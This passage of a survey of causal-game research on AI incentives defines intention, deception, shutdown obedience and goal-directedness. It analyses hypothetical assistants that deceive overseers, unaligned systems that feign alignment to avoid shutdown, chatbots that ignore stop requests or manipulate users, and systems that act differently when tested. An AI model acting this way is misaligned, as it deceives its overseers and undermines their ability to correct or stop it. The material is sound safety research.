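Suppose the seller has the car inspected. A single-agent calculation holds the buyer's policy fixed, which is right if the inspection is secret. The seller then keeps the car if it is sound and sells it if it is faulty, for an expected payoff of 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.12, which is 0.12 more than without the inspection. But a buyer who knows about the inspection will infer that any car on offer is faulty and refuse it. The seller's expected payoff is then 0.72, which is 0.28 less than without the inspection, so the single-agent calculation has the wrong sign.

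So a multi-agent definition of value of information has to specify which agents know about the new information link. The partly visible interventions of Mishra and colleagues provide a way to do this.

### Which policies should the definition consider?

Carey leaves a full multi-agent analysis to future work, but his thesis includes definitions for a single agent with several decisions, which offer a partial model for that analysis. His example is a lock whose two-digit combination is 99. If the agent enters 9 first, it has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit, because the lock opens only if that digit is also 9. It has no such incentive if it enters 8 first, because the lock will then stay shut whatever the second digit is.

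He therefore defines four versions of each incentive at a given decision. Depending on the version, the incentive must hold for all optimal policies, for at least one optimal policy, for all policies, or for at least one policy, optimal or not. On the second digit, it holds for all optimal policies but not for all policies. The version that requires only one policy of any kind is the weakest, so if the single-decision test rules that version out, it also rules out the other three.

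Carey compares these versions to properties that hold in all or some Nash equilibria of a game, which suggests one way to extend them to several agents. Similarly, *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses a policy profile to state what one agent intends when another agent is present.

The two versions give different results for the assistant in the original game. The assistant has no instrumental control incentive on the overseer's decision in any equilibrium, but it does have one under at least one overseer policy, which is to trust the reports. The equilibrium version is the one to use for predicting how a well-informed overseer and the assistant will behave. An overseer deciding whether to start trusting the assistant needs the weaker version, because it shows that trust would let the assistant's reports influence the decision. Neither version shows whether the assistant would use that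 influence honestly.

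## Intention, deception and shutdown defined in causal games

An incentive describes what an agent could gain by influencing a variable, but not why it chose its policy. Words such as "manipulate" and "deceive" usually imply a reason for acting, and many researchers avoid using them for AI systems because there is no agreed way to identify a system's reasons. In a causal model, we can define these words by how the agent would act if circumstances were different.

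### Intended effects and side effects

*The Reasons that Agents Act* starts from a test for intention. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that action also guaranteed the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the payout is worth 10 to Bob and the garage 4. Setting the fire gives him 6, and leaving the garage alone gives him 0. If someone guaranteed him the payout, leaving the garage alone would give him 10, so he would no longer set the fire. He therefore intends to get the payout. If someone guaranteed that the car would be destroyed, leaving the garage alone would still give him 0 and he would still set the fire, so the loss of the car is a side effect.

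The full definition has to handle agents with several reasons, and outcomes that an agent intends only in some circumstances. Let a setting be one complete assignment of values to the background variables. An agent with policy π intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if we can find a set of variables **Y** that includes the outcome's variable, and for each variable a set of settings, with these properties:

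1. The settings for the outcome's variable include the actual one.
2. Some alternative policy π̂ would be at least as good as π if the variables in **Y** took, in their chosen settings **W**, the values they have under π:

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[\mathcal U]\;\le\;\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}\big[\mathcal U_{\mathbf Y_{\pi\mid\mathbf W}}\big]$$

3. No smaller set of variables or settings would be enough.

We need a set of variables because one reason may not be enough. In another of the paper's examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, and she would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. She intends all three, but the third clause excludes another effect of her donation, being signed up for a newsletter.

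The assistant from the previous section shows why we need settings. With a trusting overseer, it gets 1 by always reporting "clean" and would get 0.8 by reporting honestly, since one system in five is faulty. If faulty systems would run whatever it reported, honest reporting would also give it 1, so the assistant intends the overseer to run faulty systems. On this comparison, it doesn't intend the overseer to run sound systems, because they would have run after an honest report too.

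Under this definition, whether an agent intends an outcome can depend on which alternative policies the modeller considers. The paper describes a recommender that can keep a user watching with either content the user likes or addictive content, and concludes that if it shows addictive content, it intends the user to watch. But if the only alternative considered is showing content the user likes, both policies perform equally well. There is then no advantage to explain, so under the definition the recommender does not intend the user to watch. The paper's conclusion requires a worse alternative, such as a policy that ignores what the user likes.

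Intention has the same graphical test as an instrumental control incentive, but an agent can have the incentive without the intention. Suppose Bob dislikes Alice, and the loss of her car is worth 1 to him. The fire now gives him 7, and it would give him only 6 if the car survived, so he has an instrumental control incentive on the car. But he would still leave the garage alone if the payout were guaranteed, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car. If the garage were worthless to him, the fire would give him 11 and the guaranteed payout only 10. He would then give up the fire only if both the payout and the loss of the car were guaranteed, so he would intend both outcomes.

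The definition counts necessary means as intended. If a robot fetches coffee and has to resist being switched off to do it, the robot intends to resist. The definition also makes intention depend on the agent's model of the world. For example, Louis wants to kill his uncle and, while driving to his uncle's house, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis doesn't intend that death, because in his model the pedestrian and the uncle are different people.

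Under a related definition that Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed in 2018, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it intends to influence the corresponding variable and the outcome is the best one possible under its policy. Suppose some users fall asleep with the recommender's app running, and this earns the recommender more than any other outcome. On the 2018 definition, the recommender intends users to watch only when they fall asleep, although it can't affect whether they fall asleep. *The Reasons that Agents Act* proves that its definition avoids this problem, because an agent intends only outcomes that its decision causes in the agent's own model.

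Lawyers sometimes also treat side effects as intended if the agent knew they were almost certain, such as the deaths of passengers when someone bombs a plane for the insurance money. The definition leaves these out, so under it a system could knowingly do great harm without intending it.

### Testing for intention in trained systems

We can't usually inspect an AI system's model of the world, so the paper adds a behavioural version of the definition. Instead of comparing utilities, this version checks whether the agent changes its policy when the outcome is fixed, which we can observe. The paper proves that the two versions agree if the agent is optimal under every intervention and prefers one policy to another only when it gains strictly more. The second condition matters for the assistant because every report would earn it 1 if the system were certain to run. An assistant that kept reporting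 "clean" out of habit would show no change, and the test would miss its intention.

The paper applies the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player is supposed to collect a coin. In ordinary training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers placed it in front of an agent trained this way, the agent ignored it and continued to the end, so collecting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course, so it counts as intending to get the coin.

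The paper also tries the test on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. A user who fears a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 tells them to call for emergency help. When the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. The paper takes this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get help. In another case, GPT-4 has instructions to make the user say "banana". It stops hinting once the user says it, but continues if the user says "apple". These are demonstrations, and the paper doesn't report success rates over repeated trials.

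In another case, GPT-4 translates French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refuses when the user adds that they already know how to make it. It would be naive to conclude that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make C-4, even though fixing that outcome changed its behaviour. The paper suggests that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have led it to put more weight on avoiding harm.

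This problem affects the other prompts too. In a causal model, we can fix an outcome without changing the rest of the situation, but a sentence in a prompt also gives the system new evidence, which it may be responding to.

### Deception with and without beliefs

*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) defines an incentive to deceive without mentioning beliefs or intentions, because attributing these to AI systems is contentious. In its example, an AI system is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with human preferences, and only the system knows which. The system chooses whether to help humans, and a human who sees the choice decides whether to shut it down. The system gets 10 for staying on and −10 for being shut down. It also gets 1 for acting according to its type (helping if aligned, not helping if unaligned) and −1 for acting against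 it. The human gets 1 for keeping an aligned system on or shutting down an unaligned one, and −1 otherwise.

In one equilibrium, the system always helps, and the human would shut it down only if it didn't. An unaligned system gets −1 + 10 = 9 this way, whereas revealing its type would give it 1 − 10 = −9. It has an incentive to deceive the human about its type because three conditions hold:

1. The system has some worse policy, here revealing its type, to which the human would respond by acting differently.
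2. The system would have no such influence if the human could observe its type directly.
3. A human who observed the type would act differently from how the human acts in the equilibrium.

This definition is deliberately broad. It covers deception as a side effect and cases where an AI system denies a human information that the system itself doesn't have, and it can also apply to honest error.

Suppose our assistant still gets 1 whenever the system runs, but loses 2 if it reports "clean" after detecting a fault. Its sensor misses one fault in twenty and never gives a false alarm. Honest reports and a trusting overseer now form an equilibrium, and all three conditions hold. If the assistant always reported "clean", the overseer would respond by stopping every system. An overseer who could see faults directly would ignore the assistant and also stop the 1% of systems whose faults the sensor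 missed. The assistant therefore has an "incentive to deceive" even though it reports exactly what it detects.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a narrower definition that does include belief and intention. One agent deceives another about a proposition if, in some setting:

- the first agent intends to cause the second agent's decision;
- the second agent believes the proposition;
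- the first agent does not believe it;
- the proposition is false.

To read belief from behaviour, we can build on the comparison that Ward and colleagues make between what someone does and what they would do if they observed the truth. On this test, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would after observing that the proposition is true, and would act differently after observing that it is false. We can apply this to the proposition "there is no fault" when the system is in fact faulty:

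| | Assistant intends the run | Overseer believes "no fault" | Assistant believes "no fault" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always reports "clean" to a trusting overseer** | yes | yes | no | deception |
| **Reports honestly, but the sensor misses the fault** | yes | yes | yes | honest error |
| **Always reports "clean" to an overseer who always stops the system** | no | no | no | no deception |

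In the second row, the assistant reports "clean" as it would if it had observed a sound system, and it would report a fault if it observed one. In the first row, it reports "clean" in either case, so its behaviour shows no belief that the system is sound. An assistant with no sensor that always reported "clean" would be classified the same way, because the definition requires only that the deceiver lack the belief, not that it know the truth.

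As written, the check can also classify an honest agent as a deceiver. Suppose the overseer wrongly assumes that a system without faults has a new battery, and would not run a system with an old battery. The assistant truthfully reports no fault, and the overseer runs the system. All four conditions hold for the proposition "the battery is new", although the assistant didn't cause that mistake. A stricter definition would require the deceiver to have caused the false belief.

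The 2023 experiments tested the check in two small games. Without any mitigation, the agent in the first game learned a deceptive policy. Shielding, which uses the check to keep the agent from deceiving, produced the best honest policy in both games. The alternative, training the agent on a path-specific objective, removes the reward for influencing the other agent. It worked in the first game, but in the second the agent learned nothing useful because it could gain only through such influence.

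Researchers who study deployed systems generally use looser definitions. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They argue that existing systems, including Meta's game-playing system CICERO, had already learned to do this. An assistant whose sensor always missed one kind of fault might count as deceptive under their definition, even if it reported honestly. Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* requires an attempt to systematically cause a false belief to accomplish something, so its definition also covers lies that nobody believes. A 2025 survey, also called *AI Deception*, described deception as an empirically demonstrated risk in language models and AI agents. It takes its definition from animal signalling theory, so its evidence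 doesn't show that those systems meet all four conditions above.

### Shutdown without harm

A system that can deceive its overseer may also be able to avoid being switched off. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) models this problem with an AI system that makes two decisions. The first may influence the human, who then decides whether to request shutdown. The second is whether to obey. A separate variable S indicates whether the system, including any other agents it has created, has really shut down. The human's utility is U, with zero as the neutral level.

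Three conditions together guarantee that the human's expected utility is not negative:

- The system is obedient if it would certainly shut down after a request: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is a request to shut down.
- The human is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the system continue is worse on average than shutting it down.
- The system is cautious if shutting it down would not leave the human below the neutral level on average: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

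To see why, consider anything the human might know when deciding. If they request shutdown, an obedient system shuts down. If they don't, vigilance implies that continuing is at least as good as shutting down. So in every case the human does at least as well as they would after a shutdown, and caution makes that at least zero on average:

$$\mathbb E[U]\;\ge\;\mathbb E[U_{S=0}]\;\ge\;0$$

Carey and Everitt illustrate this with a chatbot that some users benefit from and others don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the users gain 1 if the conversation continues, the other half lose 3, and shutdown normally gives 0. Breaking any one condition can then cause harm:

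| What the chatbot does | Condition that fails | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaves users free to decide, and obeys** | none | 0.5 |
| **Ignores requests to stop** | obedience | −1 |
| **Persuades every user not to ask** | vigilance | −1 |
| **Makes itself so indispensable that stopping costs a user 5** | caution | −1 |

In the last row, even a vigilant user who loses 3 by continuing won't ask the chatbot to stop, because stopping would be worse.

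The do() in the definition of obedience also matters because a chatbot that made sure nobody ever asked it to stop would trivially obey every request it received. With the do(), obedience depends on what the chatbot would do if a request came anyway.

The guarantee holds on average, so individual users can still be harmed. It also permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt describe a system that cures cancer while manipulating a human into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human does not have to shut it down, because the benefits outweigh the harm.

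Conversely, a human can benefit from a system's behaviour without being in control of it. One example policy manipulates the human and then does the opposite of what the human asks, yet still shuts down whenever it should.

Carey and Everitt define their conditions by behaviour and its consequences rather than intention, partly because behaviour and consequences are easier to test. But vigilance still requires the human to know enough about what the system will do, and a human who can't work this out may have to ask the system.

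### Why correct feedback may not produce honesty

In 2021, Paul Christiano and co-authors posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a system to report what it believes, even about facts its developers can't check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalises the problem with two causal influence diagrams, one for the real environment and one for the system's beliefs about it. An answer is truthful if it matches the real value of a variable, and honest if it is the value the system considers most probable given its observations. For example, if a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, the referee will sometimes make an honest call that is not truthful.

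If a system is capable enough and observes enough to identify the truth, it will be honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding true answers therefore seems a promising way to train for honesty, although developers can only reward answers that an evaluator judges to be true.

A system might be trained to judge whether pieces of code are correct, with a human engineer as the evaluator. If 5% of the training examples contain subtle flaws that the system can recognise but the engineer misses, an honest system agrees with the engineer 95% of the time, while a system that predicts the engineer's judgement agrees every time. More generally, by the first impossibility theorem, if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally in training is dishonest.

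The second theorem covers training in which the evaluator makes no mistakes:

1. Remove the flawed examples, so that the engineer judges every training example correctly.
2. "Report the truth" and "report what the engineer would say" now give the same answers throughout training, and both earn full reward.
3. On new code with subtle flaws, the engineer makes mistakes and the two policies give different answers.
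4. A training method that is indifferent between systems that perform optimally in training may therefore produce the one that predicts the engineer.

The theorem depends heavily on its definition of "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. The proof mainly shows that the dishonest system does as well in training as the honest one. The theorem doesn't give the probability that training will produce the dishonest system. In the paper's abstract, Friedl and colleagues go further and claim that no training strategy based only on behaviour produces an honest agent with certainty. That follows only if all such strategies are indifferent, but a learning algorithm might reliably favour one of two policies that earn the same reward.

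The model also assumes that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, and that every question is about the value of a variable. The first theorem requires, among other conditions, that the system's answer affects nothing in the environment except its reward. Neither theorem rules out an honest system or covers methods that use evidence about a system's internal workings to choose between the two policies. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work explore feedback from interpretability research, which studies those workings.

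### The limits of the available interventions

The second theorem also shows the main difficulty with inferring belief and intention from behaviour. Suppose engineers test our assistant by planting faults, and it reports every one. It might be honest, or it might report only the kinds of fault that engineers know how to plant. The tests can't distinguish these policies, although the second would deceive the overseer about other faults.

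This objection concerns the evidence more than the definitions. The behavioural definition of intention refers to what an agent would do under an intervention, whether or not anyone can carry out that intervention. In a fully specified game, we can compute what the agent would do, and the deception check does so by going through every setting. We have to infer what a trained system would do in situations nobody has tried. *The Reasons that Agents Act* acknowledges that its method requires a causal model shared by the observer and the agent, as well as enough interventions, and that checking every minimal set of outcomes is infeasible in practice.

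A single clear case can show that an assistant deceives, just as moving one coin was enough to show that the first CoinRun agent was not simply trying to collect it. To conclude that an assistant never deceives, we would have to test every relevant situation or have some reason to think that its behaviour in the tests carries over to the rest. That reason is harder to find if the system can tell when it is being tested, because its policy may depend on whether a fault looks planted.

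Examining the system's internals could provide such a reason, but developers would need to test the method of examination too. They would have to calibrate a measure of the system's beliefs on questions they can already answer, and on those questions it could give the same readings as a measure of what the system expects a human to say.

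## Defining an agent by how it adapts

The definitions of incentive, intention and deception all start from a diagram in which the modeller has already marked the decision nodes. If the modeller marks the wrong nodes, correct reasoning can still lead to a false conclusion about the system. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose using experiments to determine which nodes are decisions. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

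A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

### Earlier definitions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can treat something as an agent when it is useful to predict its behaviour by supposing that it pursues a goal. He called this the intentional stance. Kenton and colleagues present their definition as either an alternative to the intentional stance or a more precise version of it. They object to an earlier attempt to make the stance precise, not to the stance itself.

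In that 2018 attempt, Laurent Orseau and co-authors classify a system as an agent if its behaviour can be described more briefly in terms of a goal. Kenton and colleagues object that this can't work for a system that makes a single choice between two options, because its behaviour already has a very short description. The method also considers only what a system actually does. The rock does exactly what something trying to block the pipe would do, so the method could classify it as an agent.

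Alex Flint's 2020 account describes optimising systems, which move predictably towards a small set of target states. It doesn't specify which part of such a system is the agent and which is the environment. Flint adds that one can redirect an optimising system towards other targets. Kenton and colleagues doubt that this identifies the decisions, because changing almost any variable in a causal graph changes the outcome. For example, a mouse looking for food would end up somewhere else whether we changed its tastes or tilted the floor.

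Richard Ngo's account of goal-directed systems requires much more than Kenton and colleagues' definition, including self-awareness and planning. Kenton and colleagues want a notion that also covers simple systems, and they consider theirs closest to Scott Garrabrant's description of agents as ways for the future to influence the past. An agent chooses a different policy beforehand if an action would have different effects later.

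### A mouse on ice

In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse gets 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't, so going right pays

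$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$$

and going left pays 0.3.

Suppose someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time. The payoffs for going left and right swap, and a mouse that knows about the move should go left. The payoffs also swap if the cheese stays where it was but the mouse now slips to the wrong side 75% of the time. If both changes happen, going right is best again. In general, if p is the probability that the mouse lands on its chosen side and q is the probability that the cheese is on the right, going right has an advantage of (2p − 1)(2q − 1) over going left.

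A small change may therefore not show whether the mouse adapts. If q falls from 0.9 to 0.6, going right still has an advantage of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so even a mouse that adapts perfectly will behave as before. The experimenter has to try changes that make a different policy better.

The mouse must also be able to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine that it plays the game many times and learns from earlier rounds. Moving the cheese in every round is then a pre-policy intervention, which the mouse can adapt to. Moving it in a single round, after the mouse has settled on a policy, is a post-policy intervention, which the mouse can't adapt to.

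### From experiments to a game graph

The experiments use a mechanised graph, in which each variable has an extra parent that fixes how it depends on the others. The mouse's graph has three of these mechanism variables: the mouse's rule, the slip rate and the cheese distribution. The first algorithm finds the arrows:

1. Pick two variables and fix all the others by intervention.
2. Vary one of the pair. If the other responds under some setting of the rest, draw an arrow to it.
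3. Repeat for every ordered pair.

The mouse's rule changes when either the slip rate or the cheese distribution changes and the other is held fixed, so the algorithm draws an arrow from each of them to the rule.

The mouse cares about where it ends up only because of the cheese, and these arrows don't yet show that. The algorithm therefore looks for terminal edges, which mark the variables that an agent values for their own sake. An arrow from the mechanism of A to the mechanism of B is terminal if it passes two tests:

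- Cut A off from its children, so that they no longer respond to it. The mechanism of B must still respond to the mechanism of A.
- Cut B off from its children. The response must now disappear.

The arrow from the slip rate fails the first test because the mouse would have no reason to respond to the slip rate if it found cheese equally often wherever it ended up. The arrow from the cheese distribution passes the first test because finding the cheese has no children to cut off. It also passes the second test, because a mouse that slid at random whichever way it tried to go would have no reason to respond to the location of the cheese.

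The second test excludes mechanisms that respond to a change for reasons unrelated to their own effects. Suppose the cheese sits in a refrigerated box that chills the floor, so moving the box changes the slip rate. The slip rate would still change even if the mouse's position affected nothing, so this arrow isn't terminal and the floor doesn't count as an agent.

The second algorithm turns the result into a game graph. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leaves it. All other variables are chance nodes. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if a chain of terminal edges connects them. For the mouse, the algorithm finds one agent, which chooses a direction and wants cheese.

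The third algorithm converts a game graph back into a mechanised graph. It gives every node a mechanism and uses s-reachability to find which mechanisms matter to each decision rule. It marks an arrow from a utility's mechanism as terminal if the decision can affect that utility along a path that avoids the agent's other utilities. (The printed pseudocode doesn't state that the node must be a utility, but the text and the proofs assume it.)

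Under suitable assumptions, converting a game graph to a mechanised graph and back returns the original. Converting a mechanised graph to a game graph and back can lose arrows. For example, a game graph cannot show that the refrigerated box affects the slip rate, so the conversion would drop that arrow.

### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms recover the true game graph if the system is a causal game that meets five assumptions:

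1. Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.
2. After any change to the mechanisms, every agent chooses optimally in every situation, including situations that never arise.
3. Agents always break ties in the same way, so they never switch policies without a reason.
4. Only decisions have terminal edges running into their mechanisms.
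5. Experimenters can make any variable depend on its parents in any deterministic way.

An appendix also requires the model to have exactly one solution under every intervention. The job-market game has many equilibria, so it doesn't meet this requirement. But each experiment tests one decision rule while holding all the others fixed, so there is never a need to choose between equilibria.

Kenton and colleagues regard the first assumption as the most restrictive. When a human and a robot share one utility, the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. It would also treat two programs that each send half of a stolen file as one agent. A possible remedy is to assign decisions to different agents if a single agent making them all would lack sufficient recall. That would correctly separate the two programs, but it would also split one forgetful program into two agents.

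The first assumption also excludes an agent that can affect its own payoff only by influencing another agent's policy. The algorithm would classify that agent's decision and payoff as chance nodes.

A trained network probably fits the other assumptions less well. Training usually stops at a good policy, not the best one, and it has little effect on behaviour in situations that rarely occur. Ties are also a problem, because two training runs that start from different random weights can produce different policies with the same reward. An experimenter might mistake this difference for a response to whatever else changed between the runs.

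The fifth assumption is the hardest to satisfy. If a system adapts only through retraining, every change requires a new training run. A binary variable with k binary parents can depend on them in 2^(2^k) deterministic ways, which is 16 for two parents and more than 10³⁰⁰ for ten. Two runs may be enough to find an arrow, if they produce different policies for the right reason, but the experimenter would have to try every combination to show that there is no arrow. With the graphical incentive tests, negative results are easier to establish than positive ones, because a negative result holds whatever numerical values the model has.

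### Thermostats and frozen policies

The definition gives different verdicts on an artefact and on the larger system that includes whoever or whatever made it:

| System | Change | Response | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock in a pipe** | the pipe is wider | the rock stays the same size | no |
| **Thermostat** | the heater now cools the room | it still turns the heater on when the room is cold | no |
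| **Thermostat and designers** | the designers know that the heater cools | they build a different thermostat | yes |
| **Trained policy with frozen weights** | the cheese moves to the left | it still goes right, and now gets 0.3 | no |
| **Training process** | the cheese moves before training | it produces a policy of going left, which gets 0.7 | yes |

The first three cases and the verdicts on the last two come from Kenton and colleagues. The last two cases use the mouse's numbers here. A thermostat responds to temperature, but it would not respond to a change in what its switch does. Its designers would have responded to that change, so the adaptation belongs to the larger system that includes them.

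The same reasoning applies to the rock. If a plumber chose it to fit the pipe, the plumber and the rock together adapt to the pipe's width. Almost any useful object becomes part of an agent once we include the person who chose it. Kenton and colleagues accept this and consider it an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

An incentive diagram of a training environment therefore models what training will favour. The trained network may not pursue the same goal when conditions change. The CoinRun agent, for example, ignored the coin when it was moved.

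### Language models that adapt within a conversation

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but unlike a frozen policy, it may still adapt when the effects of its actions change. Suppose a language model controls a heater, and a user tells it that the "on" command now cools the room. If the model starts to send "on" when the room is too hot, it has adapted without retraining.

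Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents because people usually adapt when suitably informed of such a change, and they mention natural language as an easy way to inform them. By that standard, this language model is also an agent, at least with respect to the heater. Their general rule that frozen policies aren't agents doesn't rule this out, because the reason they give is that a frozen policy won't adapt.

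One could object that the user's message is just another observation, and that it doesn't change the model's decision rule, which maps every possible conversation to a reply. But we could also describe a person as following a fixed rule that maps everything they have experienced to what they do next. If this doesn't stop the person from being an agent, it is hard to see why it should stop the model.

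Whether the heater counts as an agent depends on whether the modeller treats its behaviour as a mechanism or as an observed variable. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of the definition in general, using the example of a mouse that sees which side the cheese is on. The discovery algorithms find an agent if the model includes variables labelled as mechanisms but not if it omits them, even though the two models are essentially the same.

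For the heater, it seems reasonable to treat each conversation as one game. The policy is then how the model maps temperatures to commands for the rest of the conversation, and the effect of those commands is a mechanism. An experimenter could vary that mechanism and tell the model about each change. They could also tell the model that its commands no longer reach the heater, then check that further news about what the heater does no longer changes its policy. The experimenter would need to run several such tests, because a model may react to the wording of a message rather than to the change it describes.

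Even then, a yes-or-no verdict would not show how many kinds of change a system can adapt to. The algorithm draws an arrow if the policy responds to any one change, so a model that adapts only to a reversed heater gets the same arrow as an engineer who could adapt to any fault.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question with a score. They follow Dennett more closely, and ask how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal:

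1. Choose a decision and a utility function that the system might be pursuing.
2. For each level of expected utility the system could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it.
3. Find which of these policies best predicts the system's behaviour.
4. Compare its predictions with those of a policy that chooses entirely at random.

The difference is the system's maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy π, it is

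$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal U}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{D}\Big(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\tfrac{1}{|D|}\Big)\Big]$$

where π′ ranges over the policies from step 2 and |D| is the number of options at D.

Suppose a mouse sees the cheese and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best predictor gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

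Rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score, and a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from its effect on the cheese.

In small grid-world experiments, the score fell as policies became more random. MacDermott and colleagues also report that it fell as the goal became easier to reach, because success is then weaker evidence of a goal. Their figures mostly support this. The score for the best policy fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three, but rose to 18.9 with four.

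The score depends only on how a system behaves in the conditions tested, so it can't distinguish a frozen policy from one that would adapt. It is also oddly high for the rock. If rocks come in ten sizes and only one blocks the pipe, a rock of that size scores ln 10, or about 2.3, more than any mouse with one choice can get. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as evidence of a goal, and a perfect fit is some evidence that somebody chose the rock. They suggest that also measuring behaviour under interventions might combine the strengths of the two approaches.

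Their score is also not very informative about the text a language model produces. Any policy that doesn't randomise has the maximum score with respect to its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions.

### Tests on language models

A system can also fail at a task because it lacks the ability, not because it isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's performance with what it could achieve by using its abilities fully:

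$$\text{goal-directedness}=\frac{\text{actual}-\text{random}}{\text{full use of abilities}-\text{random}}$$

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, taking as many noisy measurements of each block as it liked. The researchers first tested how accurately the model estimated the height of a single block, then simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy. The blocks were 5 to 10 cm high, so a random tower averages 15 cm. If the simulated towers averaged 16.8 cm (an invented figure) and the model's real towers averaged 16.2 cm, the model would have gained 1.2 cm over random instead of 1.8 cm, for a score of 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

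Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

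The models ranked similarly across the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. However, the test covers only the goal given in the prompt. A model that skips measurements might be pursuing another goal it learned in training, such as keeping its answers short. All eight models are also well behind current systems, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

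*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to the experiments that Kenton and colleagues describe, because it tests how an agent responds to changes in its environment. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, but it also responded to goal-like cues that were irrelevant to the task. An agent that adapts only to achieve its goal would ignore such cues. The study also used probes to check whether information about the goal could be read from the model's internal activations.

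### What an agent must know in order to adapt

A system that adapts well to many changes seems to need some knowledge of cause and effect. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this claim in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Suppose we know an agent's best policy after every intervention in a large class, including random mixtures of interventions. For almost all decision problems, these policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects the agent's utility.

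We can see how this works by removing the ice, so that the mouse goes straight to the side it chooses. The cheese is on the right with probability q, which the mouse knows and we don't. We announce that with probability λ we will put the cheese on the left, and that otherwise we will leave it where it is. The cheese is then on the right with probability (1 − λ)q, and the mouse should switch from right to left when this falls below one half. If the mouse switches at λ = 4/9, then

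$$q=\frac{1}{2(1-\lambda)}=0.9$$

We can infer q less precisely from an imperfect mouse. If its choices can fall short of the best expected payoff by up to 0.1, it might switch anywhere between λ = 0.39 and λ = 0.5, and we could only conclude that q is between about 0.82 and 1. Richens and Everitt show that when the shortfall is small, the error grows in proportion to it. They also prove a converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find good policies after such interventions.

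A system can count as an agent by definition if it adapts to one change, but the theorem assumes that it adapts well to all the interventions in the class. If the system has to be retrained after every change, its new policies may reflect what it learned from each new environment, and the original network need not have contained a causal model. The conclusion that an agent already has a causal model is more convincing when the agent is only told what has changed, as the mouse was.

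The 2024 theorems exclude decisions that affect the environment, so they don't cover the mouse on ice or most tasks in which an AI system takes a series of actions. They also exclude changes to the agent's objective. Richens and Everitt list in-context learning as an example of such a change, so the theorems don't establish what a language model has learned when it is given a new task in a prompt.

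Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do allow actions to affect the environment. Their agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, and succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. From its choices, one can estimate the probability P that an action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

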